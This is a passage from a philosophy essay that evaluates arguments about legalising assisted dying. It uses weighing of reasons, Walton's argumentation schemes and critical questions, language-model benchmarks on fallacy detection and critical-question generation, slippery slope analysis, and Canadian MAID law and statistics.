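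He is right that the label does not help with the weighing. Bermejo-Luque (2019), in *Appraisal of Conductions*, likewise thinks we can assess these arguments without new standards of inference. But the marbles differ from moral cases because we can check the conclusion about them independently of the reasons for it. Hitchcock illustrates this difference with two other arguments. In one, somebody infers from a woman's symptoms that she is pregnant, which a test can confirm or refute independently of the symptoms. In the other, a traveller infers from a resort hotel's clean beach and other features that it is worth going back to. No separate test exists, because being worth going back to consists in having such features. The same is true of whether the law should permit assisted dying. The next few draws may reveal a mistake about the marbles, but we can only check the weight we gave a moral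 reason by looking at the reasons again.

### Reasons that cancel or reverse one another

According to holism about reasons, what a fact counts for, and how much, can depend on what else is true. In Dancy's example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it. Adding up a list of pros and cons, by contrast, treats each reason as having a fixed weight.

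The kidnappers' threats cancelled John's reason to keep his promise. A reason can also reverse. The support of a patient's children for a request to die ordinarily counts in favour of granting it, because they know the patient well and do not want to lose them. But if a nurse has heard the children complain about the cost of care, their support becomes a reason to delay.

Two pros can also weaken each other. Severe pain is a reason to help a patient, and so is a competent request. But Govier mentions that people in severe pain may be unable to make rational decisions about their lives. For patients in the worst pain, the first reason may be strongest when the second is in doubt, so an evaluator who gives both full weight will overrate the case for helping them.

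Hitchcock calls Govier's procedure "highly atomistic". By his count, an argument with three pros and two cons would require nine judgments of quantity: one for each consideration, one for each side as a whole, one for the difference between the sides, and one for how large a difference is enough. An error in any of them could change the verdict. He also points out that Govier never carries out the last steps for her own example, and he finds it hard to imagine what doing so would look like.

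A defender of adding up reasons can describe them more fully. "The patient asks for help" is an unreliable reason, but "the patient asks for help, is free of pressure and can think clearly" is much more reliable. This reply is reasonable, and it suggests finding out how the reasons affect one another before giving any of them a weight. This is harder to do for a law than for one patient, because the same reasons may combine differently in each case the law covers.

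### Weighing the case for assisted dying

Suppose a supporter argues that each year the law would let 400 patients escape suffering that treatment cannot relieve. Safeguards would fail to catch four patients who asked to die only because their relatives pressed them. The supporter says that the relief of the 400 outweighs the deaths of the four, and concludes that the law should permit doctors to help. (The figures are invented.)

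An evaluator can begin by noting that the supporter has not mentioned the fear that the rules will widen or the objection about a doctor's role. The supporter may think the second has no weight, but should then say so and give a reason.

The next step is to check the figures. Some of the 400 might have found relief with better palliative care. The figure of four may include only reported cases, and relatives who press a patient are unlikely to report themselves. If the true figure is 40, the law spares ten patients, not a hundred, for each wrongful death. If the evidence for the higher figure came out only later, the supporter may have reasoned well from what was known at the time, but nobody should now rely on the conclusion.

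The evaluator can then check whether the reasons interact, for instance by asking how many of the 400 were in too much pain to think clearly. There may also be other options. A longer waiting period might reduce the four to two, and more money for palliative care might reduce the 400, with or without a change in the law.

None of these criticisms depends on how bad the evaluator thinks a wrongful death is, so both opponents and supporters of assisted dying could accept all of them. The evaluator could use the same checks on an opponent who discussed the four deaths but never mentioned the patients in pain.

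The supporter's remaining judgment is that one wrongful death is less bad than leaving a hundred patients in pain that nothing can relieve. Evaluators have to rely on their own values to call this judgment mistaken, but they can check whether the supporter applies it consistently. For example, a new painkiller might relieve 400 dying patients a year but kill four others who wanted to live. A supporter of assisted dying who would ban this drug would need to explain why the two cases differ, and so would an opponent who would allow it.

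The supporter might say that assisted dying, unlike the drug, respects a patient's choice about how to die. The opponent might say that deaths from the drug are accidents, whereas in assisted dying a doctor supplies the means of death on purpose. Neither consideration is in the figures, so the evaluator has to add both to the list and can then ask whether each one counts and how it affects the others.

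## Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Evaluators who weigh the reasons for and against a law can easily overlook something important, such as a third option or an expert's bias. Argumentation schemes give them questions to ask. A scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument. It has premises and a conclusion, with letters standing for the parts that vary between arguments, and a set of critical questions about ways such arguments can fail.

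*Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017) traces schemes back to Aristotle, who listed general principles from which speakers could draw arguments. The best-known modern list comes from the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who described about thirty schemes in 1996. His 2008 book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, *Argumentation Schemes*, has about sixty main ones.

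One of the simplest schemes is argument from sign, as when a hiker sees bear tracks in the snow and concludes that a bear has passed. An evaluator first identifies the scheme and fills in its slots: A (there are tracks) is true here; B (a bear has passed) is generally true when its sign, A, is true; so B is true here. The evaluator then asks the scheme's two critical questions: how strongly does the sign correlate with the event, and would some other event explain the sign better? If the tracks are clear and nobody faked them, the presumption stands, and anyone who still denies that a bear passed should give a reason.

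Walton regards presumptive reasoning as inherently tentative. Blair disagrees in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998). If Ann has promised to return Bob's book on Monday, and other things are equal, there is nothing weak about the inference that she ought to return it then. Blair seems right, since an inference that could fail in unusual circumstances may still be very strong in ordinary ones.

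### Three schemes common in ethics

Practical reasoning goes from a goal to an action. Macagno and Walton acknowledge that the usual scheme for it leaves out values. Walton, in *Evaluating practical reasoning*, therefore replaced his old scheme with two new ones, one purely about means and ends and the other including values. In slightly simplified wording, the 2008 book gives value-based practical reasoning this form:

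- Premise 1: I have a goal, G.
- Premise 2: My values support G.
- Premise 3: Doing A is necessary (or sufficient) for me to achieve G.
- Conclusion: I should do A.

It has seven critical questions:

1. What other goals do I have that might conflict with G?
2. How well do my values support G?
3. What other actions would also achieve G?
4. Which of all these actions would achieve G most efficiently?
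5. Which of them is best in the light of my values?
6. Is it practically possible for me to do A?
7. Would A have consequences bad enough to outweigh the value of G?

Argument from analogy has two premises:

- Premise 1: Case 1 is generally similar to case 2.
- Premise 2: A is true in case 1.
- Conclusion: A is true in case 2.

Its questions are:

1. Do the cases differ in ways that undermine the similarity?
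2. Is A really true in case 1?
3. Is there a third case that is also similar to case 1, but in which A is false?

Argument from expert opinion also has two premises:

- Premise 1: E is an expert in a field that includes the claim A.
- Premise 2: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

Each of its six questions has a name:

1. Expertise: How credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
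3. Opinion: What did E say that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: Is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: Does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: Does E have evidence for A?

### Practical reasoning about assisted dying

The original argument about assisted dying mentions neither a goal nor a value, so an evaluator who fills in the slots has to supply both. The agent is the legislature, and its goal is to spare dying patients suffering that treatment cannot relieve. Compassion is the value that supports this goal. Allowing doctors to help patients die would achieve the goal, so the legislature should allow it.

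The third premise needs correcting before anyone asks a critical question. Permission is not sufficient to relieve suffering, because a patient must also ask for help and a doctor must be willing to give it. It may not be necessary either, if sedating patients until they die counts as relief. A supporter can instead argue that permission would spare many patients suffering. This claim is weaker than the scheme requires, but it is still a reason for the law.

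Question 1 covers other goals, such as protecting frail patients and preserving trust in doctors. Question 3 covers alternatives, such as sedation and better palliative care. A legislator might find that assisted dying would relieve more suffering than sedation (question 4) and still prefer sedation because they believe doctors must never intentionally end a life (question 5). Question 6 covers whether enough doctors would take part and whether they could reliably assess competence. Question 7 covers pressure on patients and the fear that the rules will widen. Arguments from consequences and slippery slope arguments are also separate schemes with their own critical questions.

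The legislature can weigh a bad answer to question 7 against the suffering of dying patients, but the scheme has no rule for how much weight to give that answer.

Question 2 is too weak for ethics because it is only about whether the goal fits the agent's own values, which may be bad. A man whose goal is to get his inheritance, and who values money above his mother's life, could answer it satisfactorily. An evaluator should therefore also ask whether the values deserve support.

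### Comparing assisted dying with refusing treatment

The supporter's earlier comparison with switching off a ventilator is an argument from analogy. Case 1 is the patient on the ventilator, and case 2 is a dying patient who asks for a lethal drug. Both patients are competent, choose to die sooner, and need a doctor to act. The supporter concludes that since the law should let the first patient choose death, it should let the second.

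Opponents will answer the first critical question by distinguishing between letting a disease kill and supplying the means of death. Supporters may reply that switching off a machine can also be killing. If a greedy nephew switched off his aunt's ventilator without her consent, few people would say that he had merely let the disease kill her. Opponents can then say that the doctor, unlike the nephew, is ending a treatment that the patient has a right to refuse.

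This suggests a second difference. People have a right not to have others do things to their bodies without consent, and the first patient is exercising it. The second patient is asking for help, and a right to be left alone does not include a right to be helped. The supporter can accept this and say that the law would let willing doctors help without giving anyone a right to demand it.

The second question is whether the law should let the first patient choose death. Most people on both sides will say yes, but an opponent might say that the law should let patients refuse a burdensome treatment, which is not quite the same thing. The third question requires another case. A competent patient may refuse antibiotics, but a doctor need not prescribe them to one who demands them for a cold. So even if a patient's refusal settles the matter, a request may not. The supporter can reply that antibiotics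 do nothing for a cold, whereas the lethal drug would end the suffering.

By this point, the two sides have moved from arguing about whether the cases are similar to arguing about which differences matter. Using the scheme has at least led them to name those differences.

### Who has to answer a critical question

Walton thinks an argument that fits a scheme shifts the burden of proof to anyone who doubts the conclusion. In 2005, he and the philosopher David Godden described two views about what the doubter must do to shift it back. On one view, asking a critical question is enough, and the argument fails until the arguer answers it. On the other, the doubter must give evidence that something is wrong.

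Neither view works well for every question. If asking is always enough, a stubborn opponent can block any argument without offering evidence, by asking "Are you sure the specialist isn't biased?" and then "What about the colleague who vouches for her?" If the questioner must always bring evidence, an arguer can cite a specialist without knowing anything about her qualifications, and the argument stands as long as nobody else knows about them either.

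Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Walton proposed a compromise in Carneades, a computer model of argument. It distinguishes ordinary premises, which the arguer must support; assumptions, which hold until somebody questions them; and exceptions, which the questioner must establish. Suppose a supporter of assisted dying cites a palliative specialist to argue that treatment cannot relieve a particular patient's pain. The six questions about expert opinion would work roughly as follows.

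| Question about the specialist | Who has the burden |
|---|---|
| Is pain relief her field? | The supporter, from the start |
| Did she really say that treatment cannot relieve the pain? | The supporter, from the start |
| How credible is she as an expert? | The supporter, once somebody asks |
| Does she have evidence, such as an examination of the patient? | The supporter, once somebody asks |
| Is she untrustworthy? | The opponent |
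| Do other specialists disagree with her? | The opponent |

This is sensible, because the supporter can produce the specialist's notes much more easily than prove that she has no bias of any kind.

The same approach can extend to other schemes. Any two cases differ somehow, so someone who rejects an analogy should name a difference and explain why it matters. A supporter of a new law should have considered obvious alternatives, such as better palliative care, and should answer as soon as anyone asks about them. But an opponent who says a cure may be coming should have some evidence of one.

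The burden of proof is harder to assign when an argument predicts bad consequences. Ordinarily, someone who predicts that relatives will press patients into asking should support the prediction. But if Freeman is right that the evidence people need depends on how serious a mistake would be, a legislator may have to investigate a danger to life before anyone has shown that it is real. The scheme alone therefore cannot determine who has the burden.

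### Where a scheme's authority comes from

People often argue badly, so a common pattern of argument is not necessarily a good one. Blair complains that Walton takes the force of his schemes for granted and that his list of them "seems to drop from out of the blue". If schemes only describe how people argue, an evaluator needs some reason beyond an argument's fit with a scheme to accept its conclusion.

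Blair argues that a good scheme makes it inconsistent to accept the premises and the scheme, know of no exception, and still deny the conclusion. Someone who does this is treating the less plausible view as the more plausible one. He adds that each scheme needs its own justification. For arguments from expert opinion, the justification is that experts have knowledge and nobody can know something false, so an expert's word is some evidence of truth.

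When people use the analogy scheme to argue about what ought to happen, they rely on fairness, which requires treating similar cases similarly. Blair imagines a speeding driver who objects to a ticket because the police let faster drivers go. The officer replies, "You are the one I caught." Fairness gives the driver's complaint some force, but other considerations override it. A full defence of the scheme would also have to defend fairness.

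Walton and his colleagues offer two justifications for using schemes. Macagno and colleagues describe the first as inductive: researchers have used schemes to analyse thousands of real arguments and found the patterns common and influential. The second, which Walton developed with Giovanni Sartor, is that using a scheme serves a person's goals better than using none or using the available alternatives. For example, someone who has to decide today may do better by trusting an expert than by spending a month collecting evidence.

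The first justification does not answer Blair, because bad patterns can also be common. In *Annotating Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020) classified the arguments in the first 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They counted 28 general attacks on a person's character and only three appeals to expert opinion, but being more common did not make the attacks better arguments.

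The second justification is better for factual questions, because people can check whether trusting doctors' prognoses usually leads to true beliefs. Blair's approach is more useful for moral questions, where people cannot check in the same way whether a scheme leads to true conclusions. They can still ask whether somebody is treating like cases alike without knowing the right answer to either case.

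In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer judges the schemes by an epistemological theory, which holds that arguments should lead people to justified beliefs, and concludes that many of the schemes are fallacious. An evaluator should therefore not assume that an argument has any force merely because it fits one of Walton's schemes.

### Incomplete lists

Blair also asks how anyone could know that a list of critical questions is complete. He explains that the questions are about conditions that tend to defeat arguments of a given pattern. He says that if the answers show that none of these conditions holds, there is no reason left to deny the conclusion. That is true only if the list covers every such condition.

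None of the seven questions for practical reasoning is about whether the agent's values are good, or directly about whether the action is wrong in itself, which is what an opponent means by saying that helping a patient die betrays a doctor's role. The length of the list also varies. The computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, with Peter McBurney, published a version of the scheme with sixteen questions.

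Walton replies that his catalogue was never final. Visser and colleagues, who include Walton, say that nobody should regard the known set of schemes as "complete or immutable". This is reasonable for researchers, who can add a question when they find a new way for arguments to fail. But an argument may pass every question on the current list and still be bad. A catch-all question such as "Is anything else wrong with it?" would make the list complete, but it wouldn't help anyone find the fault.

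In *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, Becker treats the questions as possible counterarguments. He finds the approach easy to teach and use but not fully satisfactory as a theory. That seems fair, since a list of questions can be useful without covering everything that could be wrong with an argument.

A score based on the list needs more caution. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed method for auditing commitments that AI agents make, includes the share of applicable critical questions that have answers among its measures. Such a measure gives a supporter who answers six of the seven questions about practical reasoning the same credit whether the unanswered question is about efficiency or about patients who might die wrongly.

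### Arguments that fit several schemes

Suppose a legislator says, "Our neighbours permit assisted dying, and their leading palliative specialist says that frail patients there are safe, so we should permit it too." An evaluator who reads this as an argument from analogy will ask how the countries differ. One who reads it as an appeal to expert opinion will ask about the specialist's evidence, and one who reads it as practical reasoning will ask about alternatives. Evaluators who dislike the conclusion could choose the scheme whose questions are hardest to answer, perhaps without realising it.

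Schemes can also be more or less general. In Blair's example, June tells a friend with a sore knee to take ibuprofen because his doctor prescribed it. Her argument could fit a scheme about doctors who prescribe treatments, or a more general one about authorities who recommend solutions to problems. An evaluator using the narrower scheme would naturally ask about side effects, which might not occur to someone using the more general one.

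Walton responded by starting with real arguments that seem to fit two schemes, grouping related schemes into clusters, and then fitting the clusters into a larger system. Macagno and colleagues also recommend combining schemes, using one for each step of a complex argument. This works well for the legislator's argument, in which the specialist's opinion supports the claim that frail patients are safe in the neighbouring country, and the analogy extends that claim to the legislator's own country. The evaluator should ask the critical questions for expert opinion at the first step and those for analogy at the second.

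Combining schemes does not help when two of them fit the same step. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Argumentation Schemes*, a review of the 2008 book, reproduces a scheme in which an agent tells an expert about a goal and the expert replies that a certain action is necessary or sufficient to achieve it. A nurse's advice to a patient who wants to die at home could fit this scheme or the ordinary one for expert opinion. The safest policy is to ask the critical questions for both, since an argument can fail in either way. This takes longer, but it keeps the verdict from depending on which scheme the evaluator chose.

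### How well people identify schemes

Visser and colleagues had two trained annotators classify the 505 arguments from the Clinton–Trump debate, using a decision tree of yes-or-no questions to choose among Walton's sixty main schemes. The annotators found a scheme for 491 of the arguments. For example, they labelled Clinton's argument that anybody too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun as practical reasoning from analogy.

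Walton, Reed and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.723 between the two annotators, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result for a choice among sixty options, but it is based on only about fifty arguments, the roughly one-tenth that both annotators labeled.

Other studies have found much less agreement. Visser and colleagues describe one in which annotators with little training, using a different set of schemes, reached a kappa of 0.1. This rose to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. In another, six coders classified 256 arguments from a Canadian provincial election and sometimes struggled because key terms in the schemes were vague.

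The annotators of the Clinton–Trump debate also had an advantage, because earlier annotators had already marked where the arguments were. Lindahl, Borin and Rouces, in *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation*, report that when two annotators had to find the arguments themselves, one found 345 and the other 195. The first most often chose the scheme "evidence to a hypothesis" and the second "correlation to cause". Two evaluators of a moral essay may therefore disagree about which passages are arguments before they choose a scheme, and so ask different questions.

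### What language models can do

Researchers have begun to use schemes in tests of models' moral reasoning, as in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026). Models are often good at recognising a scheme but may not be able to tell whether somebody has used it well.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, separated recognizing an argument's scheme from detecting a fallacy. A climate argument that cites a climatologist and one that cites a talk-show host both appeal to authority, but only the second is fallacious. For each of many fallacious online comments, the researchers had a language model write two good arguments on the same topic, one using the same scheme as the fallacy and one using a different scheme.

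A classifier trained to detect fallacies wrongly flagged 16.6% of the ordinary non-fallacious comments in its benchmark, but 58.9% of the good arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy. When a good argument used a different scheme, the classifier labelled it as the fallacy matching that scheme 85.9% of the time. Human annotators checked 72 of the same-scheme arguments and judged 67 valid, so bad test items explain little of the result.

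Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task, did better but made the same kind of mistake. It flagged 37.6% of the good same-scheme arguments, compared with 24.1% of the ordinary comments. This difference reversed when the task was only to say whether each text was fallacious, without naming a type. The models also had to answer without reasoning step by step. Part of the problem may therefore come from how the task was set up, and the experiment does not show how well a model would do if it worked through the critical questions first.

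Other researchers have tested whether models can come up with critical questions themselves. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions and asked journalists and fact-checkers which of nearly 5,000 questions could challenge the arguments in them. The annotators' kappa was 0.54, so they agreed only moderately about which questions were useful.

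Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. About 57% of the questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on average, were useful. Some models relied heavily on templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker had for a claim. Models were much worse at judging whether questions were useful. Without human-labelled examples for comparison, their agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

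*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams tried to improve on this. The winning system's questions were useful 67.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes how the winning team gave a model each scheme's definition and question templates, then had a model select the best three candidate questions. Only half of the candidates had to use the schemes, because using them for every candidate made the questions less varied.

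Three of the four best teams reported that schemes helped, but others saw no improvement, and one found that schemes made its questions rigid. These systems used models several generations old, so current models would probably score higher.

Some errors were basic. When Clinton referred to a trade agreement without naming it, many systems invented the missing details. Most passages from *Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme about moral questions, were difficult. In one, a speaker clearly argued that the law should protect borrowers over lenders, but the systems often misidentified which side the speaker was on.

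## Arguments from consequences and slippery slopes

Two of the three common objections to assisted dying are predictions. Opponents expect relatives to press frail patients into asking for help, and they expect the rules to widen over time. Supporters make predictions too, for instance that a new law would spare dying patients pain. Both sides are arguing from consequences. In the 2008 catalogue by Walton, Reed and Macagno, this scheme has a positive and a negative form:

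- Positive: doing A would plausibly have good consequences, so we should do A.
- Negative: doing A would plausibly have bad consequences, so we should not do A.

Both forms have the same three critical questions:

1. How likely are the consequences?
2. What evidence supports the prediction, and is it enough?
3. Are there consequences of the opposite kind that we should take into account?

Suppose an opponent of assisted dying predicts that relatives will pressure one patient in fifty into requesting it. Interviews with nurses in countries that already permit it would be better evidence for this than a newspaper column. The opponent must also consider opposite consequences, such as the pain that other patients would escape. A supporter who predicts less pain has to give evidence too, and has to consider the pressure from relatives.

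Only the difference an action makes counts for or against it, so an evaluator should also ask what would happen without it. Some relatives may already press patients into refusing treatment. If those relatives would press the same patients into asking for help to die, the new law would not have created the pressure, though it might make death quicker and more certain.

### When consequences are the wrong kind of reason

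Arguing that an act is wrong because it causes harm is legitimate, but arguing that a claim is false because believing it would cause harm is a fallacy. An opponent of assisted dying commits this fallacy by saying that treatment must be able to relieve all pain because patients would despair if they thought otherwise. Their despair is a reason for doctors to choose their words carefully, but it is not evidence that treatment can relieve all pain. A supporter commits the same fallacy by saying that relatives do not pressure patients because parliament would never pass the law if people believed they did.

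Arguments from consequences are harder to judge when the conclusion is a moral claim. For example, someone might argue that patients have no right to help to die, because frail people would feel obliged to ask for it if everyone believed in such a right. This argument is legitimate if it is about a legal right, since legislators are deciding whether to create one. But most philosophers would call it fallacious if it is about a moral right that exists whatever the law says. Rule consequentialists would disagree, because they think the correct moral rules are the ones whose general acceptance would have the best results. On their view, the effects of believing in a right bear on whether it exists.

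Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong, or required, for reasons other than their results. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient for his organs, even to save five others. An opponent of assisted dying who thinks doctors must never intentionally end a life can object on similar grounds, and evidence that safeguards work well will not answer that objection. Supporters can also be deontologists, since they may think competent people have a right to decide about their own deaths that modest harms to others do not override.

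None of the scheme's three questions covers this, so an evaluator has to ask separately whether consequences could justify the act at all. But most deontologists count consequences among the reasons for and against a law. A legislator who thinks helping patients die is always wrong should still care whether a ban leaves some of them in agony.

### Walton's account of the slippery slope

A slippery slope argument is a negative argument from consequences with several stages. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, gives a scheme for it, which in simplified wording has these premises:

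- First step: Somebody is considering an action.
- Sequence: That action would lead to a second, the second to a third, and so on.
- Grey zone: Part of the sequence has no clear point at which to stop.
- Loss of control: The person can stop before some point in the grey zone, but after it will have to go on to the end.
- Bad end: The last action in the sequence would be a catastrophe.

The conclusion is that the person should not take the first step. An opponent of assisted dying might use this scheme to argue that a law for dying adults would lead to a law for people with chronic illnesses, then to one for people who are merely tired of life, and finally to doctors ending the lives of people who never wanted to die.

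The hardest premise to defend in a slippery slope argument is the loss of control. The argument needs this premise because otherwise one could take the first step and stop there. But people often can stop. For example, a parliament that has passed one bill can usually vote against the next. Walton acknowledges that it is hard to find even one example in the literature that meets all the requirements for a reasonable slippery slope argument, though he tentatively offers one.

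Walton (1992) studied more than fifty cases of slippery slope arguments and argued that they can reasonably shift the burden of proof, although many textbooks list them as fallacies. According to Wibren van der Burg, who reviewed the book, Walton holds that these arguments vary in strength but are "rarely outright fallacious".

*Where do slippery slopes live* (Stancu, 2026) lists the book's four types of slippery slope as slopes of precedent, causal slopes, slopes of vagueness, and a type that combines the other three. Each type calls for different evidence.

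A causal slippery slope argument relies on a prediction about how people will behave. Once assisted dying is legal, for example, families may come to see it as normal, and patients who do not ask for it may start to feel selfish. Sociologists could look for such changes in countries where it is already legal.

A precedent slope relies on fairness. If the law helps a patient who has six months of pain left, a patient with ten years of the same pain can argue that their case for help is stronger. To resist this argument, a supporter of the law has to name a relevant difference between the two patients, as with any argument from analogy.

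A slippery slope argument from vagueness relies on the lack of a sharp boundary. If a patient with six months to live is terminally ill, then it seems that a patient with six months and a day is too, and adding more days eventually leads to a healthy person. The usual reply is that legislators can draw a line anyway, as they do for speed limits and the voting age. This reply works against the argument from vagueness, but a patient just outside an arbitrary line can still appeal to precedent. This may be why arguments from vagueness and from precedent so often occur together.

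### How one decision can make another likelier

The American law professor Eugene Volokh uses a looser definition of a slippery slope, which does not require anyone to lose control. Someone may oppose a tolerable or even good decision A because it would make a much worse decision B more likely. *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of people who opposed same-sex marriage because they thought it would make legal polygamy more likely. They could admit that the two are different and still predict that judges and legislators would fail to distinguish between them.

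Volokh's definition is more useful to a legislator. If A raises the chance of something terrible from 1% to 20%, that is a serious reason against A, even though parliament would probably stop in time.

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes several ways A can lead to B. One is that A lowers the cost of B. A city that has already bought street cameras can add face recognition cheaply, so voters who would have rejected the whole system as too expensive may accept the addition. Similarly, a country that has trained doctors and set up review committees for dying patients could extend the service to others at little cost.

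Another mechanism is that A changes attitudes, because some people infer that whatever the law permits must be acceptable. This is a poor inference from "is" to "ought", but a prediction about how people will vote only requires that they make it.

A middle position can also be hard to administer. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, from the same blog, notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test for obscenity hard to apply. Doctors might likewise find "six months to live" so hard to judge that legislators drop the requirement.

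Slippery slopes can also start from prohibitions. If a mild ban works badly, people who dislike seeing the law flouted may support harsher enforcement. In this way, a ban on helping patients die could lead to police searching the homes of bereaved families.

The least obvious mechanism involves voters who rank the middle position last. Suppose a 100-member parliament can choose no law on assisted dying, a narrow law for dying patients, or a broad law that also covers chronic illness.

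| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No law | Narrow | Broad |
| 15 | No law | Broad | Narrow |
| 15 | Narrow | No law | Broad |
| 40 | Broad | Narrow | No law |

The 15 members in the second row oppose assisted dying but think that, if there is a law, it is unfair to exclude the chronically ill. In a direct vote, Parliament would reject the broad law by 60 to 40. But it would pass the narrow law by 55 to 45 and, once that was in force, vote to replace it with the broad law by 55 to 45. The 60 members who prefer no law to the broad one could then repeal it, unless something prevented a vote on repeal, such as a court ruling that patients have a right to assisted dying.

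The 15 members in the third row wanted the narrow law and ended up with their last choice. If they had foreseen this, they would have voted against the narrow law, and it would have failed even though 55 members preferred it to no law. *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this kind of loss a "slippery slope inefficiency". Volokh suggests that legislators can sometimes avoid it by pairing a proposal one side wants with one the other side wants.

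### Multiplying the steps

A slope with several steps is often less likely than it sounds. Suppose that after the first law four further steps must occur before the bad end. The probability of reaching it by this route is

P(end) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ is the probability of the first further step given the law, and each later number is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have occurred. If each is 0.8, the result is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Every step is likely, but the end is more likely not to happen. If each is 0.5, the result is about 0.06, or exactly one in sixteen.

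The probability of each step in a slippery slope has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A legislator might think there is little chance that parliament will permit assisted dying for chronic mental illness, but a good chance if it has already permitted it for chronic physical illness. Multiplying the lower, unconditional probabilities would underestimate the danger. The calculation also covers only one route to the feared outcome, and there may be others.

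An opponent of the first step also has to subtract the probability of reaching the bad end without it. If the probability is 0.41 with the first step and 0.10 without it, the step adds only 0.31.

The argument can still have force when the bad outcome is unlikely. A one-in-sixteen chance of 1,600 wrongful deaths gives the same expected number of deaths as the certainty of 100. People buy fire insurance against much smaller risks. A legislator who says "that probably won't happen" has therefore not yet answered the argument.

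But small probabilities of grave harm are also easy to abuse, because an imaginative person can connect almost any proposal to a catastrophe, and usually its rejection too. A supporter might say that a ban will drive desperate patients to kill themselves violently, which could in time destroy public trust in medicine. An evaluator should look for evidence about each step and for slopes on both sides. The estimates also need care. In a four-step chain, raising the probability of each step from 0.5 to 0.6, a difference few people could defend, roughly doubles the probability of the final outcome, from 0.06 to 0.13.

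### How people judge slippery slope arguments

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, argue that the strength of a slippery slope argument depends on how probable the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. On this view, the form itself is neither good nor bad, and an argument of this kind is weak when the predicted outcome is improbable or harmless.

The three psychologists then proposed that one step might make the next more probable because people redraw the boundaries of a category when they add a case to it. Once doctors have called a patient with a year to live "terminally ill", a patient with fifteen months looks closer to the boundary than before. Three experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011) supported this explanation. The more similar the beginning and end of a slope were, the more likely people thought they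 were to belong to the same category. Anderson et al. (2025) summarise the results in *And the next thing you know* as showing that people endorsed slope arguments according to how probable the steps seemed and how much the categories overlapped.

The experiments show that people distinguish stronger slope arguments from weaker ones by features that ought to matter, but not that people estimate the probabilities correctly. We also can't infer from laboratory judgments about categories how quickly a parliament would change a statutory definition, which takes a public vote. Anderson et al. also describe a 2016 study by Haigh and colleagues, in which people found a slope argument more persuasive when its conclusion fitted the speaker's apparent attitudes, even though those attitudes have no bearing on whether the steps will occur.

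Some philosophers would prefer people to avoid slippery slope arguments altogether. David Enoch (2001) used a slippery slope argument to defend this view: people are bad at telling good slope arguments from bad ones, so using the good ones will lead them to use the bad ones. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) examines his argument, and the later experiments weaken his premise that people cannot tell the difference. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Hugh LaFollette accepts that some slope arguments are cogent but thinks it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate, because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. This may be good advice for people making arguments, but an evaluator still has to judge the slope arguments that others make.

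### Have assisted dying laws widened?

Canada's 2016 law on medical assistance in dying covered only people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), a Quebec court found this restriction unconstitutional in *Truchon* in 2019, the federal government chose not to appeal, and in 2021 Parliament opened the practice to people who were not close to death. Parliament excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness, but set the exclusion to expire in 2023. It later postponed the expiry to 2024 and then to March 2027.

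Bill C-41, which the government introduced in October 2026, would keep the exclusion in place by removing its expiry date. It would also let people with an illness such as Alzheimer's request help in advance and receive it after losing the ability to decide. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026), they would still have to be suffering intolerably at the time. The option would exist only in provinces that legislate for it. EconoTimes' *Canada Plans Advance MAID Consent as Federal Details Remain Pending* (2026) reports that Quebec has run its own system since October 2024.

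In November 2026 members of parliament voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee. The bill combines a restriction with an extension, much as Volokh suggests. Some members object to this combination. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that a Liberal who chaired a committee on the subject has joined Conservatives in asking for separate votes.

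Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) gives the number of assisted deaths each year. (The 18 cases in 2020 came from Quebec, where the court ruling took effect early.)

| Year | All assisted deaths | Growth on the year before | Of these, death not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,461 | – | – |
| 2020 | 7,469 | 36.8% | 18 |
| 2021 | 10,066 | 34.8% | 224 |
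| 2022 | 13,199 | 31.1% | 469 |
| 2023 | 15,427 | 16.9% | 625 |
| 2024 | 16,499 | 6.9% | 732 |

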